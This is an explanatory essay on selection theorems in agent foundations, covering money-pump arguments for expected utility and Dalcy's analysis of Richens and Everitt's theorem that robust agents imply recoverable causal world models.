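# Dalcy on selection theorems and the structure of agents

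## Selection theorems and Dalcy's part in the program

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the properties a system must have, or probably has, if some process selected it for doing well in a broad class of environments. The process may be natural selection, the training of a machine learning model, or a market in which bad traders go bankrupt. Selection theorems belong to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are. An agent is roughly any system, living or artificial, whose actions steer the world toward particular outcomes.

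The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, is a simple case. Suppose a gambler bets again and again at even odds on an event with probability p, greater than one half, and stakes a fraction f of their current wealth each time. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so over many bets it grows at an average rate of

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

per bet. This rate is highest at f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.6, the gambler does best to stake a fifth of their wealth. Anyone who keeps staking a different fraction falls behind, so among gamblers who reinvest their winnings nearly all the money ends up with those who bet as if they were maximizing the expected logarithm of their wealth. Compounding does the selecting here. The argument does not require that any of the winners has ever calculated a logarithm.

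### Wentworth's program

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In September 2021 he proposed on the forum LessWrong that researchers collect selection theorems and prove better ones. He began *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) by asking what the type signature of an agent is. In programming, a type signature specifies what kind of data a function takes in and returns. Theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but they differ on what an outcome is. It may be the result of a bet, a state of the world or a whole history of states. Human goals seem to concern things that people only infer and never observe directly.

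Wentworth divided the question into "representation", "interfaces" and "embedding". "Representation" covers what an agent's high-level components are and what data structure could describe them, such as a probability distribution for its beliefs and a utility function for its goals. "Interfaces" covers what passes between those components, and between the agent and its surroundings. "Embedding" covers how the abstract description relates to the agent's physical material, such as neurons or transistors.

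A bacterium shows why embedding is difficult. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described how E. coli swims up the sugar gradient around a dissolving cube. Scientists model the cell as a simple dynamical system with an occasional feedback loop. They have no method for getting from those equations to the goal, and perhaps the world model, that people easily attribute to the cell. A world model here is an internal part that tracks the outside world and that the rest of the system uses.

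He gave several reasons to expect progress. The existing selection theorems had gaps, but they seemed to him to point in a similar direction, which suggested a common underlying principle. Each theorem could assume some parts of the type signature and derive one other, so many people could work on separate pieces without duplicating each other's work, and newcomers would not have to read the whole alignment literature first. He expected most of the core ideas to merge eventually into a few fundamental theorems of agency, perhaps only one, though the program did not depend on that.

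Wentworth's boldest claim was that selection theorems, if they were good enough, would nearly solve the most difficult problems in alignment. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments how they would do so. Wentworth answered that nobody yet understands what kind of thing human values are, and so what AI should be aligned to. Nor does anyone know what to look for inside a trained network to tell whether it contains an agent with its own goals. Someone looking for such an agent needs a theorem about the network's internal structure, and Dalcy later judged the existing results by whether they met that requirement.

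Early readers liked the program. DragonGod, who reviewed the proposal on LessWrong, compared it to computational complexity theory. Computer scientists can prove that any method of sorting n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever the code or hardware, and DragonGod hoped for guarantees about AI systems that would likewise hold across architectures. DragonGod also questioned whether "agent" was the right category, since the base versions of large language models are powerful and do not fit it well. Progress was slow. About two years after the proposal, another reader, Thomas Kwa, had not seen much research on selection theorems and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage. Consistent with his impression, the index of posts in LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* has no entries between March 2023 and December 2024,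 when Dalcy's posts appear, although it omits at least one relevant post from April 2024.

### Behavior and structure

A behavioral claim is about which outputs a system gives for which inputs, while a structural claim is about the parts inside the system and how it uses them to produce those outputs. "This chess program castles early in that opening" is behavioral. "It castles because a routine inside it compared the positions several moves ahead" is structural, and it can be true of one program and false of another that plays exactly the same games.

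The distinction is older than Dalcy's posts. In October 2021, three weeks after Wentworth's proposal, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi wrote that the existing selection theorems proved only behavioral conditions, while the program's goal was to prove structural ones. Shimi also thought that no structural theorem could cover every selected agent, because selection acts on performance and can always turn up an odd agent that performs well without the expected parts. At most, one could hope to prove that nearly all selected agents have those parts, for example by showing that agents with them are in the majority or are easier for the selection process to find.

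The agent-like structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal parts of one, such as a world model and a search process. *Agent structure problem*, a short history by Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, traces the question within agent foundations to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, and conceded that neither term had a definition. The task was to find definitions that make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea. Garrabrant mostly doubted that this was possible but thought the attempt worthwhile.

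Wentworth took up the question in his 2021 proposal. A year later, after Kwa had offered $5,000 to anyone who beat him to a precise statement and proof, or who disproved the claim and proved a well-motivated weaker one, Wentworth made the question more precise in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022). A solution would have to show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows or the selection becomes stronger. By a search process he meant a part that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan, though it need not try every action in turn. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Both must be modules that, apart from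 random noise, interact with the rest of the system only through these channels.

Wentworth ruled out proofs that a system merely acts as if it had such parts, writing that "behavior equivalence gets no credit". He therefore gave zero credit to the standard coherence arguments, which show that a good agent acts as if it maximized expected utility, and to the good regulator theorem, which is about systems that control other systems.

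Alex Flint objected in the comments that one can rewrite any agent with separate modelling and planning parts so that the two are mixed together. His example starts from an agent that first forms a world model and then improves its plan in many small steps that each raise the plan's predicted score. The rewritten agent starts with some plan and draws a batch of candidate world models. It scores each candidate for its fit to the data, adjusts the plan slightly according to each one, giving more weight to those that fit better, and then repeats with a new batch. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan, yet its memory never holds a model that represents its overall beliefs. Flint granted that this generally takes more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. His objection therefore counts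 against the claim that every good agent has separate parts, but leaves open the weaker claim that agents selected for computational efficiency as well as performance will have them.

The version closest to mathematics came from Altair and a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, considered a class of environments and a class of policies. "Policy" is a neutral word for anything that turns observations into actions. Every policy runs in every environment. At each step, the policy receives an observation, updates its internal state and returns an action, and the environment changes in response. One then discards the policies that score badly overall and asks whether the rest have a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

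The environments have to be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" solves every one, but nobody would call that rule an agent. Altair hoped for a formula that would give the minimum agent structure a policy can have, given its length, running time and performance. The formula is not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined.

Altair would welcome a disproof as much as a proof. If the claim is true, observers can put a lower bound on how agentic a system is without examining its internals. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail regards such systems as less dangerous.

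### The lookup table

The usual counterexample is a lookup table, a list that pairs each possible input with an output. Suppose a thermostat reads the temperature in ten steps and turns on the heating below a certain point. A table with ten rows, each marked "on" or "off", does the same job without comparing anything to a target. A table can also play the same chess moves as a strong person or program that thinks about what the opponent may do next, by storing a move for every sequence of moves the opponent could have made. Nobody can tell the two players apart from their games alone, so a theorem whose conclusion concerns only behavior applies to both.

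The table and the program differ in size. If a system can receive k different observations at each step and its action may depend on all of them so far, a table covering T steps needs k + k² + … + kᵀ rows. The simple thermostat's table is about as short as the rule it replaces, because only the latest reading matters. A more advanced thermostat might use past readings to learn how fast the house cools and start the heating in advance. With one reading a minute, its table would need about 10⁶⁰ rows to cover the first hour. In chess, an opponent with some 30 legal moves at each turn can produce about 6 × 10¹⁴ different sequences in ten turns. A program that computes its answers does not have to get longer as the game goes on, so an upper limit on length can exclude the table but allow the program.

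Garrabrant had a different reply to the counterexample. Something had to find the good chess moves before they could go into the table, and an agent-like search may have been the only way to find them. If so, the agent-like architecture would be in the process that produced the table.

### Dalcy's texts

Dalcy's longer posts concern agents and causes, and a barometer can illustrate the terms. Low air pressure makes rain likelier and also moves the barometer's needle to "storm". A causal Bayesian network represents this with three variables, an arrow from pressure to rain, another from pressure to the needle, and a probability table for each variable given its direct causes. Suppose pressure is low on 30% of days, and it rains on 70% of those days and 10% of the others. An intervention is a change imposed from outside on how one variable gets its value, as when a child jams the needle at "storm".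 This doesn't affect the rain, because no arrow runs from the needle to the rain. Suppose also that the barometer's owner loses 10 points by getting wet and 4 by carrying an umbrella. An owner who still trusts the jammed needle carries the umbrella every day and loses 4 points each time. Since it rains on 28% of days, an owner who left the umbrella at home would lose only 2.8 points a day on average, the best possible result without other information. The owner's regret is the gap between the utility attained and the most the owner could have attained, which here is 1.2 points a day. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that one can recover a causal model from any agent that keeps its regret low under many interventions.

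Dalcy writes on LessWrong, mainly about agent foundations. They took part in a fellowship under Altair, whose group lists both of Dalcy's long posts in *Our Writings*.

Dalcy's relevant texts all date from 2024 and include short notes from June, August and October. In one note, Dalcy welcomed Richens and Everitt's result as a real selection theorem about the internal structure of agents. In a later one, they grouped it with the coherence arguments because it leaves open whether the agent uses the causal model to reach its decisions. In August Dalcy also posted a question about whether money-pump arguments unrealistically assume that the agent has no memory. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. On 14 December Dalcy published *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, where they call Richens and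 Everitt's result the "causal good regulator theorem" and discuss what it means for Wentworth's program. They published a detailed explanation of the proof on 22 December.

Wentworth hopes selection theorems will eventually describe what agents look like inside. Dalcy concluded that most existing ones cannot, because they treat the agent as a single point that takes in information and outputs a decision, with no internal parts to describe. Altair thinks program length may supply the missing step. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes that a short program that performs as well as an enormous table is a compressed version of it, and that the way the program compresses the table is its structure.

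## What coherence arguments show about an agent's goals

Coherence arguments are the best-known candidates for selection theorems. Each is meant to show that an agent whose preferences break certain rules will accept a plainly worse result than it could have had. They build on a theorem about expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

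The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, one can assign every outcome o a number u(o), its utility, such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when

Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o).

Here p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X, and each sum is an expected utility. The converse holds too, so an agent that breaks any of the axioms has no such utility function. In plain words, the axioms are:

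- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

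These axioms are enough to measure utility. Suppose a diner likes onion pizza best, then pineapple, then mushroom. We can give onion a utility of 1 and mushroom 0, then offer the diner gambles between those two until one is exactly as good to the diner as a pineapple pizza. If that gamble has a 70% chance of onion, pineapple has a utility of 0.7, so the diner would turn down a gamble with a 60% chance of onion to keep the pineapple.

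Money pumps are meant to show why an agent should satisfy the axioms, which the theorem does not explain. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to construct a separate money pump for each axiom, to exploit agents who violate it. He considers three of the arguments compelling. His argument for continuity only comes close to a money pump, because the exploiter collects a fixed payment but has a tiny chance of having to give something in return. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the later arguments assume both.

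### The pizza cycle

Gustafsson begins with a simpler rule, that preferences should not run in a circle, and this is where Dalcy got stuck. In Dalcy's example, a diner prefers onion on their pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner has an onion pizza, and a waiter charges $1 for each swap, which is less than a better topping is worth to the diner. The diner pays to swap onion for mushroom, then mushroom for pineapple, and then pineapple for onion, and ends up with the original pizza and $3 less.

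This pump works only on a diner who treats every swap as their last. Gustafsson calls such choices myopic, and he doesn't find the pump convincing either, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. A diner who knows all the offers in advance can reason backward from the end. If they held the pineapple pizza, they would swap it for onion. Accepting the pineapple would therefore mean paying to end up with onion, and they would rather keep the mushroom. So they swap onion for mushroom and stop, having paid $1 for a pizza they prefer to the one they had.

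Gustafsson targets agents who reason backward with a pump that he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. The diner again starts with the onion pizza, and the waiter makes up to three offers, stopping once the diner accepts one. The waiter first asks for $1 to go away and let the diner keep the onion pizza. If the diner refuses, the waiter offers a free swap for pineapple, and if the diner refuses that too, a free swap for mushroom. A diner who refuses all three offers keeps the onion pizza without paying.

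Reasoning backward, the diner sees that they would accept the mushroom, because they prefer it to onion. Refusing the pineapple would therefore get them mushroom, and they prefer pineapple, so they would accept the pineapple. This means that refusing to pay the waiter would get them pineapple. They would rather have onion at a cost of $1, so they pay to keep the onion pizza they already had.

Some earlier money pumps worked only if the agent kept trusting its own rationality after making an irrational choice. This one doesn't need that assumption, because backward reasoning recommends a choice at the start that ends the series of offers. Gustafsson also shows how to extend the series until the loss exceeds $1,000,000.

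### Separability and memory

In August 2024, Dalcy asked why this should worry an agent that can plan. The diner could look at the whole tree of offers, discard every ending in which the waiter has taken money for nothing, and commit to one of the others. They would then refuse all three offers. At some point this means turning down a pizza they would prefer, but Dalcy saw no rule against that if the final result is better.

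Gustafsson excludes such plans with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point in the tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Dalcy read this as an assumption that agents have no memory, and thought it very restrictive. They accepted that money pumps are an attempt to capture something intuitively wrong with cyclic preferences, but doubted that these assumptions were a good way to do it.

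One commenter on LessWrong granted that the assumption is unrealistic, but said expected utility theory remains the standard because nobody has devised a richer theory that everyone accepts. The axioms describe one-off choices with no past or future. To apply them to a real series of decisions, one has to treat whole future histories as the outcomes, and no agent can work out how its actions affect all of those.

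Another answer defended money-pump arguments on the grounds that people use preference orderings to describe systems that choose by predicting the effects of their choices. Circular orderings are useless for that, so theorists would need non-circular ones anyway. An agent that commits to a plan may escape a particular pump, but this doesn't settle whether its choices reflect an ordering of outcomes at all. A reader objected that this makes the conclusion look too natural. An agent that cares about how an outcome is reached, as well as the outcome itself, is also trying to achieve things in the world, and we can learn much less about it from money pumps.

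A later commenter rejected separability because some decision problems reward agents that care about branches they can no longer reach, but still thought that preferences cannot be circular. On this view, someone who enjoys going around in circles prefers the movement itself, not any of the states along the way.

Gustafsson replied to someone who had proposed a similar escape from his pump for completeness. He objected that an agent at a later point in the tree has no reason to rule out an option merely because it could have had something better earlier, and he wrote that the objection had nothing to do with poor memory. Suppose the pizza diner has refused to pay, refused the pineapple and now faces the mushroom offer. They remember the plan, but the $1 is no longer at stake and they prefer mushroom to the onion pizza in front of them.

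The book examines several ways of sticking to the plan anyway. If the diner refuses the mushroom while still preferring it, they act against their own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. If making the plan changes what the diner prefers, they have given up the cycle, and the argument against the cycle has succeeded. If the plan makes them unable to accept the mushroom, they had an option at the start that the original problem did not contain. Finally, they may care about keeping to plans. Gustafsson replies that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, just as having paid for a bad meal is not a reason to finish it.

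The complaint about memory fails, since separability allows the agent to remember everything. But a narrower objection survives because separability is a standard of rationality, while a selection process rewards results. The diner who refuses all three offers may be irrational, but they keep both the pizza and the dollar, so a process that selected diners for their wealth would not eliminate them here. Gustafsson notes that he is defending an argument about rationality, not an effective scheme for exploiting people, and he is untroubled by the finding that real people do not let others pump them repeatedly. A selection theorem, however, requires the exploitation to succeed.

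### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had already distinguished these two kinds of conclusion in 2023, when he argued that there are no coherence theorems. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy (one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none) unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley found that none of the cited theorems establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

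Thornley considered completeness the weakest point. An agent may lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. An agent with such a gap in its preferences violates completeness and so has no utility function.

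The money pump against gaps starts with an owner who has the egg and a dollar. They might swap both for the album, since they have no preference between the two options, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. But their preferences don't require them to make both trades. Thornley proposed that such agents never choose anything strictly worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, an owner who has traded the egg and the dollar for the album keeps the album. Thornley showed that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the possible trades and reasons backward. The pizza diner, by contrast, has to refuse a mushroom pizza that they prefer in order to avoid being pumped.

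Gustafsson discusses a policy of this kind in his book and grants that following it involves no choice against one's preferences. He objects that abandoning it would not be irrational either, because when the owner holds the album, they have no preference against taking the egg. He has also written that he sees no reason why separability should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. But Thornley is asking what capable agents will do. If the policy has no downside for an agent and protects it from every money pump for completeness, the agent has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid losses.

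A commenter countered with a small coherence theorem. If an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money in total, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles and does not show that the agent maximizes utility. The commenter had already noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent can always name a price.

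### Something to lose

In a note of 13 August 2024, Dalcy observed that the money-pump arguments also rely on a "resource", such as money, that can be added to or taken from any option. Gustafsson calls an option with a little of the resource removed a souring. He assumes that whenever an agent prefers X to Y, there is a souring of X that it likes less than X but still more than Y. In the pizza example, the assumption is that the diner would rather pay $1 for onion than have pineapple.

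The resource can be anything that matters to the agent, not only money. Gustafsson remarks that freely losing money is not irrational for someone who does not care about it. If an agent cares only about things that come in whole units, he says, the exploiter can take a small chance of a unit. But the argument still assumes that there is always something to take. Dalcy knew of no money pump that establishes this, and it is hard to see how one could, because a money pump works only if there is already something to take.

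Without such a resource, a cycle may do no harm, as the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist pointed out in a later post on preference orderings. Suppose the diner cares only about the topping. After going from onion to mushroom to pineapple and back to onion, they are in exactly the state where they started, and ten thousand more rounds would make no difference. The cycle is harmful only if money counts as part of the state. A diner who starts with onion and $10 and returns to onion with $7 is worse off, but a diner who can plan will foresee this loss.

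According to nostalgebraist, people who draw preferences as arrows tend to confuse two meanings. An arrow from A to C may mean that the agent prefers C to A, or that it will move from A to C when it can. The two meanings differ for an agent that plans, because if the only way to C is through a third state that is worse than A, a sensible agent that prefers C will move to the worse state first. Like Dalcy, nostalgebraist was not defending cyclic preferences, and suggested that the real problem with them may be that they leave a planner with no overall ranking to plan for.

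A reply to that post shows that planning does not always protect the diner. The waiter rolls a die, offers a $1 swap after each six, and stops at the first other number. Each offer is probably the last, so even a diner who thinks ahead accepts it if their circular preferences extend to gambles. After the first offer, there is a 1 in 36 chance that two more sixes follow and the diner ends up with their original dish, having paid $3.

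### Where the utility function is

Even if all these objections fail and an agent satisfies the four axioms, the theorem yields a utility function that only summarizes the agent's choices. The diner whose utilities for onion, pineapple and mushroom were 1, 0.7 and 0 need not store these numbers anywhere. A card listing the right choice for each pair of gambles on a finite menu would give the same choices, and the same numbers would describe them. The numbers are also not unique. Multiplying each by ten and adding three gives 13, 10 and 3, which fit the choices equally well, so even if the agent did store utilities, its choices would not reveal which ones.

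If outcomes are entire histories of the world, a utility function is even easier to find. Any system, including a rock, maximizes expected utility if we give a utility of 1 to every history its behavior could produce and 0 to all others. Rohin Shah has made this point about agents.

Gustafsson avoids this by treating a preference as something real in the agent, a disposition to form a mental ranking when comparing the options. The economists John Hicks and Roy Allen held a similar view in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they excluded measurable utility from economics but still understood preferences as mental evaluations rather than as after-the-fact rationalizations of behavior. On this view the agent does contain a ranking, but the argument assumes the ranking rather than deriving it from the fact that the agent does well.

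### Telling an agent from a rock

One way to exclude the rock is to change the world and see whether the system changes its behavior. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent, roughly, if changing the effects of its actions would lead it to choose a different policy. Their rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as anything an engineer could have designed, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit, by contrast, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

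Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. Kenton and colleagues represent this with extra "mechanism" variables, which stand for how each ordinary variable depends on its causes. An arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mouse's decision rule is evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese.

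Dalcy reviewed this paper in July 2024, together with an earlier version of a related one on measuring goal-directedness. They saw that interventions can distinguish an agent from something that fits its surroundings by accident, which observing a single situation cannot do. But whether something counts as an agent depends on which variables the observer chooses. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat carries on as before, so the thermostat alone does not count as an agent. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that when an AI system learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the trained policy, once frozen, generally is not.

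MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this method requires someone to label the mechanism variables by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose a score that measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. For example, suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms, against −0.69 for a random guess between two directions. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it.

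The choice of variables affects the rock's score too. In one model, the rock's size is a decision between small and large, and only a small rock blocks the pipe. The rock is always small, so it scores 0.69 for the supposed goal of blocking the pipe, the same as the perfect mouse. A second model adds a variable for the width of the pipe, which is equally likely to suit a small rock or a large one. The rock then fits only half the time, no assumption about its goal predicts its size better than random guessing, and its score drops to zero.

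## Whether a robust agent must have a causal model of its world

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the causal good regulator theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Dalcy took the theorem's name from a phrase in the paper. The theorem lets an observer use a low-regret agent's choices, as its surroundings change, to work out how the variables in its world affect one another.

Dalcy's explanation starts with the utility the agent wants to keep high. If something disturbs the direct causes of utility, the agent has to take into account how those causes work. The same applies to disturbances in the causes of those causes, and so on through everything upstream. The proof turns this intuition into a procedure for questioning the agent.

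### The agent as a policy oracle

Richens and Everitt model the world as a causal Bayesian network in which two of the variables are the agent's decision and its utility. Utility is a fixed function of its direct causes. The agent chooses the decision, which may depend on what the agent observes. They treat the agent as a policy oracle, an idealized agent that is told which intervention has been made and returns a policy for that case. For instance, an umbrella owner who is told that somebody has seeded the clouds might answer "carry the umbrella".

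Richens and Everitt restrict the questioner to local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. A local intervention can hold the temperature at 20 degrees, raise it by five degrees, or swap rain and dry weather. Without this restriction, the questioner would have to know some of the arrows in advance to avoid creating loops. For example, making the rain depend on the barometer's needle would create a loop if the needle already depended on the rain. The questioner can also mix several local interventions, choosing one at random with announced probabilities. Mixtures can give a variable any distribution, so the agent has to perform well in a very broad class of worlds. Dalcy saw this breadth as a drawback because it makes the agent less realistic.

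The questioner may also hide some of the agent's observations. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention, but Dalcy disagrees. Jamming the barometer hides the pressure from the umbrella owner, but it also affects everything else that depends on the needle. To hide the needle from the owner alone, the questioner would have to remove an arrow from the causal graph.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the world. The first is that the decision does not affect the other causes of utility, just as carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. Labelling images fits this assumption, but steering a robot through a room does not, and Dalcy considered this a major restriction. The second is that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. Dalcy found this very reasonable, since if carrying the umbrella were always best, the owner's choice would reveal nothing about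 the weather.

### Finding the chance of rain

Suppose carrying an umbrella has utility 0.7 in any weather, while going without has utility 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The umbrella's owner decides without seeing the sky. The natural chance of rain is p, which the questioner does not know. The questioner announces a mixture in which the weather is left alone with probability q and somebody makes it rain with probability 1 − q. It then stays dry with probability q(1 − p), which is also the expected utility of going without.

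At q = 0 rain is certain, so the owner carries the umbrella. As q rises, going without gets steadily better, and an optimal owner drops the umbrella when the two options are equally good. Suppose this happens at q = 0.875. The chance of rain under the mixture must then be 0.3, so

1 − 0.875(1 − p) = 0.3,

which gives p = 0.2.

Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switching point by trying many random values of q and counting how often the owner carries the umbrella. This works because the expected utility of each option changes linearly with q, so once an optimal agent drops an option as q rises, that option never becomes the best again, even if there are many options.

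The calculation uses the values 0.7, 1 and 0, and Richens and Everitt's published proof assumes that the questioner knows the whole utility function, including which variables affect utility directly. A questioner who wrongly valued the umbrella at 0.6 would conclude from the same behavior that p is about 0.31. In this small example, the questioner could find the right value by mixing forced rain with forced dry weather, because the owner would leave the umbrella at home once the chance of dry weather passed 0.7.

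### Causes further back

The same method can also identify causes that affect utility only indirectly. Suppose air pressure affects the rain. The questioner forces the pressure low without forcing the rain. Rain is then so likely that the owner carries the umbrella, so the questioner mixes this case with forced dry weather until the owner switches. If the owner switches when low pressure has a share of 0.5 in the mixture, the chance of rain in the mixture is 0.3, so low pressure must bring rain with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A similar test that mixes high pressure with forced rain might show that high pressure brings rain with probability 0.1. Forcing the pressure changes the chance of rain, so pressure is a cause of rain.

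The questioner still doesn't know how often the pressure is low. Call this probability s. Since the natural chance of rain is 0.2,

0.6s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.2,

which gives s = 0.2. The owner's choices about an umbrella have revealed how often the pressure is low, even though the owner never observes it.

The general proof repeats this step along each chain of causes. When the questioner reaches a new variable, they already know the probability tables of the variables between it and utility. They fix everything outside the chain and use a local intervention to reduce the new variable to two values, which leaves one unknown probability to solve for. They then change the fixed variables one at a time to find which ones affect that probability and are therefore direct causes of the new variable. If a variable matters only because the agent observes it, like the barometer's needle, the questioner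 leaves that one observation visible and works backward from it.

The exact theorem states that, for almost all worlds that meet the two assumptions, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the arrows and probabilities of the causal network of everything upstream of utility. The exceptions are finely balanced worlds. For example, a variable may change how widely another fluctuates without ever changing the expected utility of any option, so the agent has no reason to respond to it. Drawing the probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution would produce such a world with probability zero.

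Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the causal network can work out optimal policies for these interventions, and for any other utility function over the same variables. They therefore describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. A doctor who can judge risks well after any such change, without first experimenting on the new patients, must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms are related.

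### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents are not optimal. Suppose the umbrella owner's regret can be as high as 0.02, and the true chance of rain is still 0.2, so going without is worth 0.8q. The owner may drop the umbrella as early as q = 0.85, when going without is worth 0.68, or as late as q = 0.90, when it is worth 0.72. A questioner who assumes the owner switches at exactly the optimal point will estimate p at between about 0.18 and 0.22. Halving the regret roughly halves the error. Richens and Everitt's approximate theorem shows that, in general, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow linearly with regret when regret is small.

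Errors also carry over to causes further back. In the equation for s, an error of 0.02 in the natural chance of rain becomes an error of 0.04, because the questioner divides by 0.5, the difference between 0.6 and 0.1. If pressure had a much weaker effect on rain, the error would be much larger, and the questioner might not be able to tell whether pressure mattered at all. The model recovered under the approximate theorem may therefore miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with two hidden variables, and showed that it can recover the network from the choices of imperfect agents.

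While working through the proof, Dalcy found three further conditions that it seems to use without stating them, though they allowed that they might be mistaken:

- The imperfect agent does not randomize. An owner who goes without an umbrella one time in fifty when rain is certain loses only 0.014 on average, but has no single switching point.
- The agent's regret is low for each observation separately. If it only had to be low on average, an owner could ignore a barometer reading that occurs on 2% of days.
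- The agent switches between options at nearly the same points as an optimal one, without going back and forth in between. This makes no difference in the umbrella example, because an owner who wavers between 0.85 and 0.90 still carries the umbrella for a share of the values of q that lies in that range.

### Why Dalcy changed their mind

In the June 2024 note welcoming the theorem, Dalcy wrote that a robust agent must internally represent something with the same form as a causal model, because the agent can answer every causal question about the variables upstream of utility. In the same note, they criticized Wentworth's improved version of the good regulator theorem for treating the regulator as a black box.

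By December, Dalcy was making the same criticism of Richens and Everitt's result. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* called the term "world model" misleading, because the theorem shows that someone can reconstruct the causal network by questioning the agent, but not that the agent uses the network.

Suppose an owner follows a lookup table with a row for each hundredth of q. The rows up to 0.87 read "umbrella" and the others read "no umbrella". This owner makes almost no mistakes, and the questioner can calculate the chance of rain, 0.2, from the known utilities and the point where the entries change. But 0.2 appears nowhere in the table. The June reading was wrong because the owner need not be able to answer causal questions, even though the owner's choices contain enough information to settle all of them.

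Dalcy also pointed out that the recovered model is expressed in variables the questioner chose. Someone could question a person or a language model about health in terms of diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy, and then in terms of sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness. The procedure would give two different causal networks for the same mind. A genuine model of the world would divide up the world in its own way, whichever variables the questioner chose. Dalcy compared the recovered network to the utility function in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which need not exist inside the agent either.

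Dalcy still considered the theorem an advance. It formalizes the usual argument for world models, deals with causes as well as correlations, and covers imperfect agents. They were especially enthusiastic about using it to infer what a person or language model implicitly believes about any chosen set of variables. The result is also stronger than the original good regulator theorem. As Richens and Everitt note, that theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, possibly the same way for every state.

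### How the agent learns of the change

Dalcy's other objection was that a policy oracle is a poor model of an agent. The umbrella owner observes nothing, yet responds correctly to every announced value of q. Real agents learn of changes through senses that are part of the same world, while the oracle receives information about interventions from outside it.

In a reply under the post, Richens agreed that the setup is unnatural but argued that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder than adapting to an announced one. An agent that can adapt using only its senses could also adapt if the change were announced, since it could ignore the announcement. The theorem therefore applies to such an agent as well.

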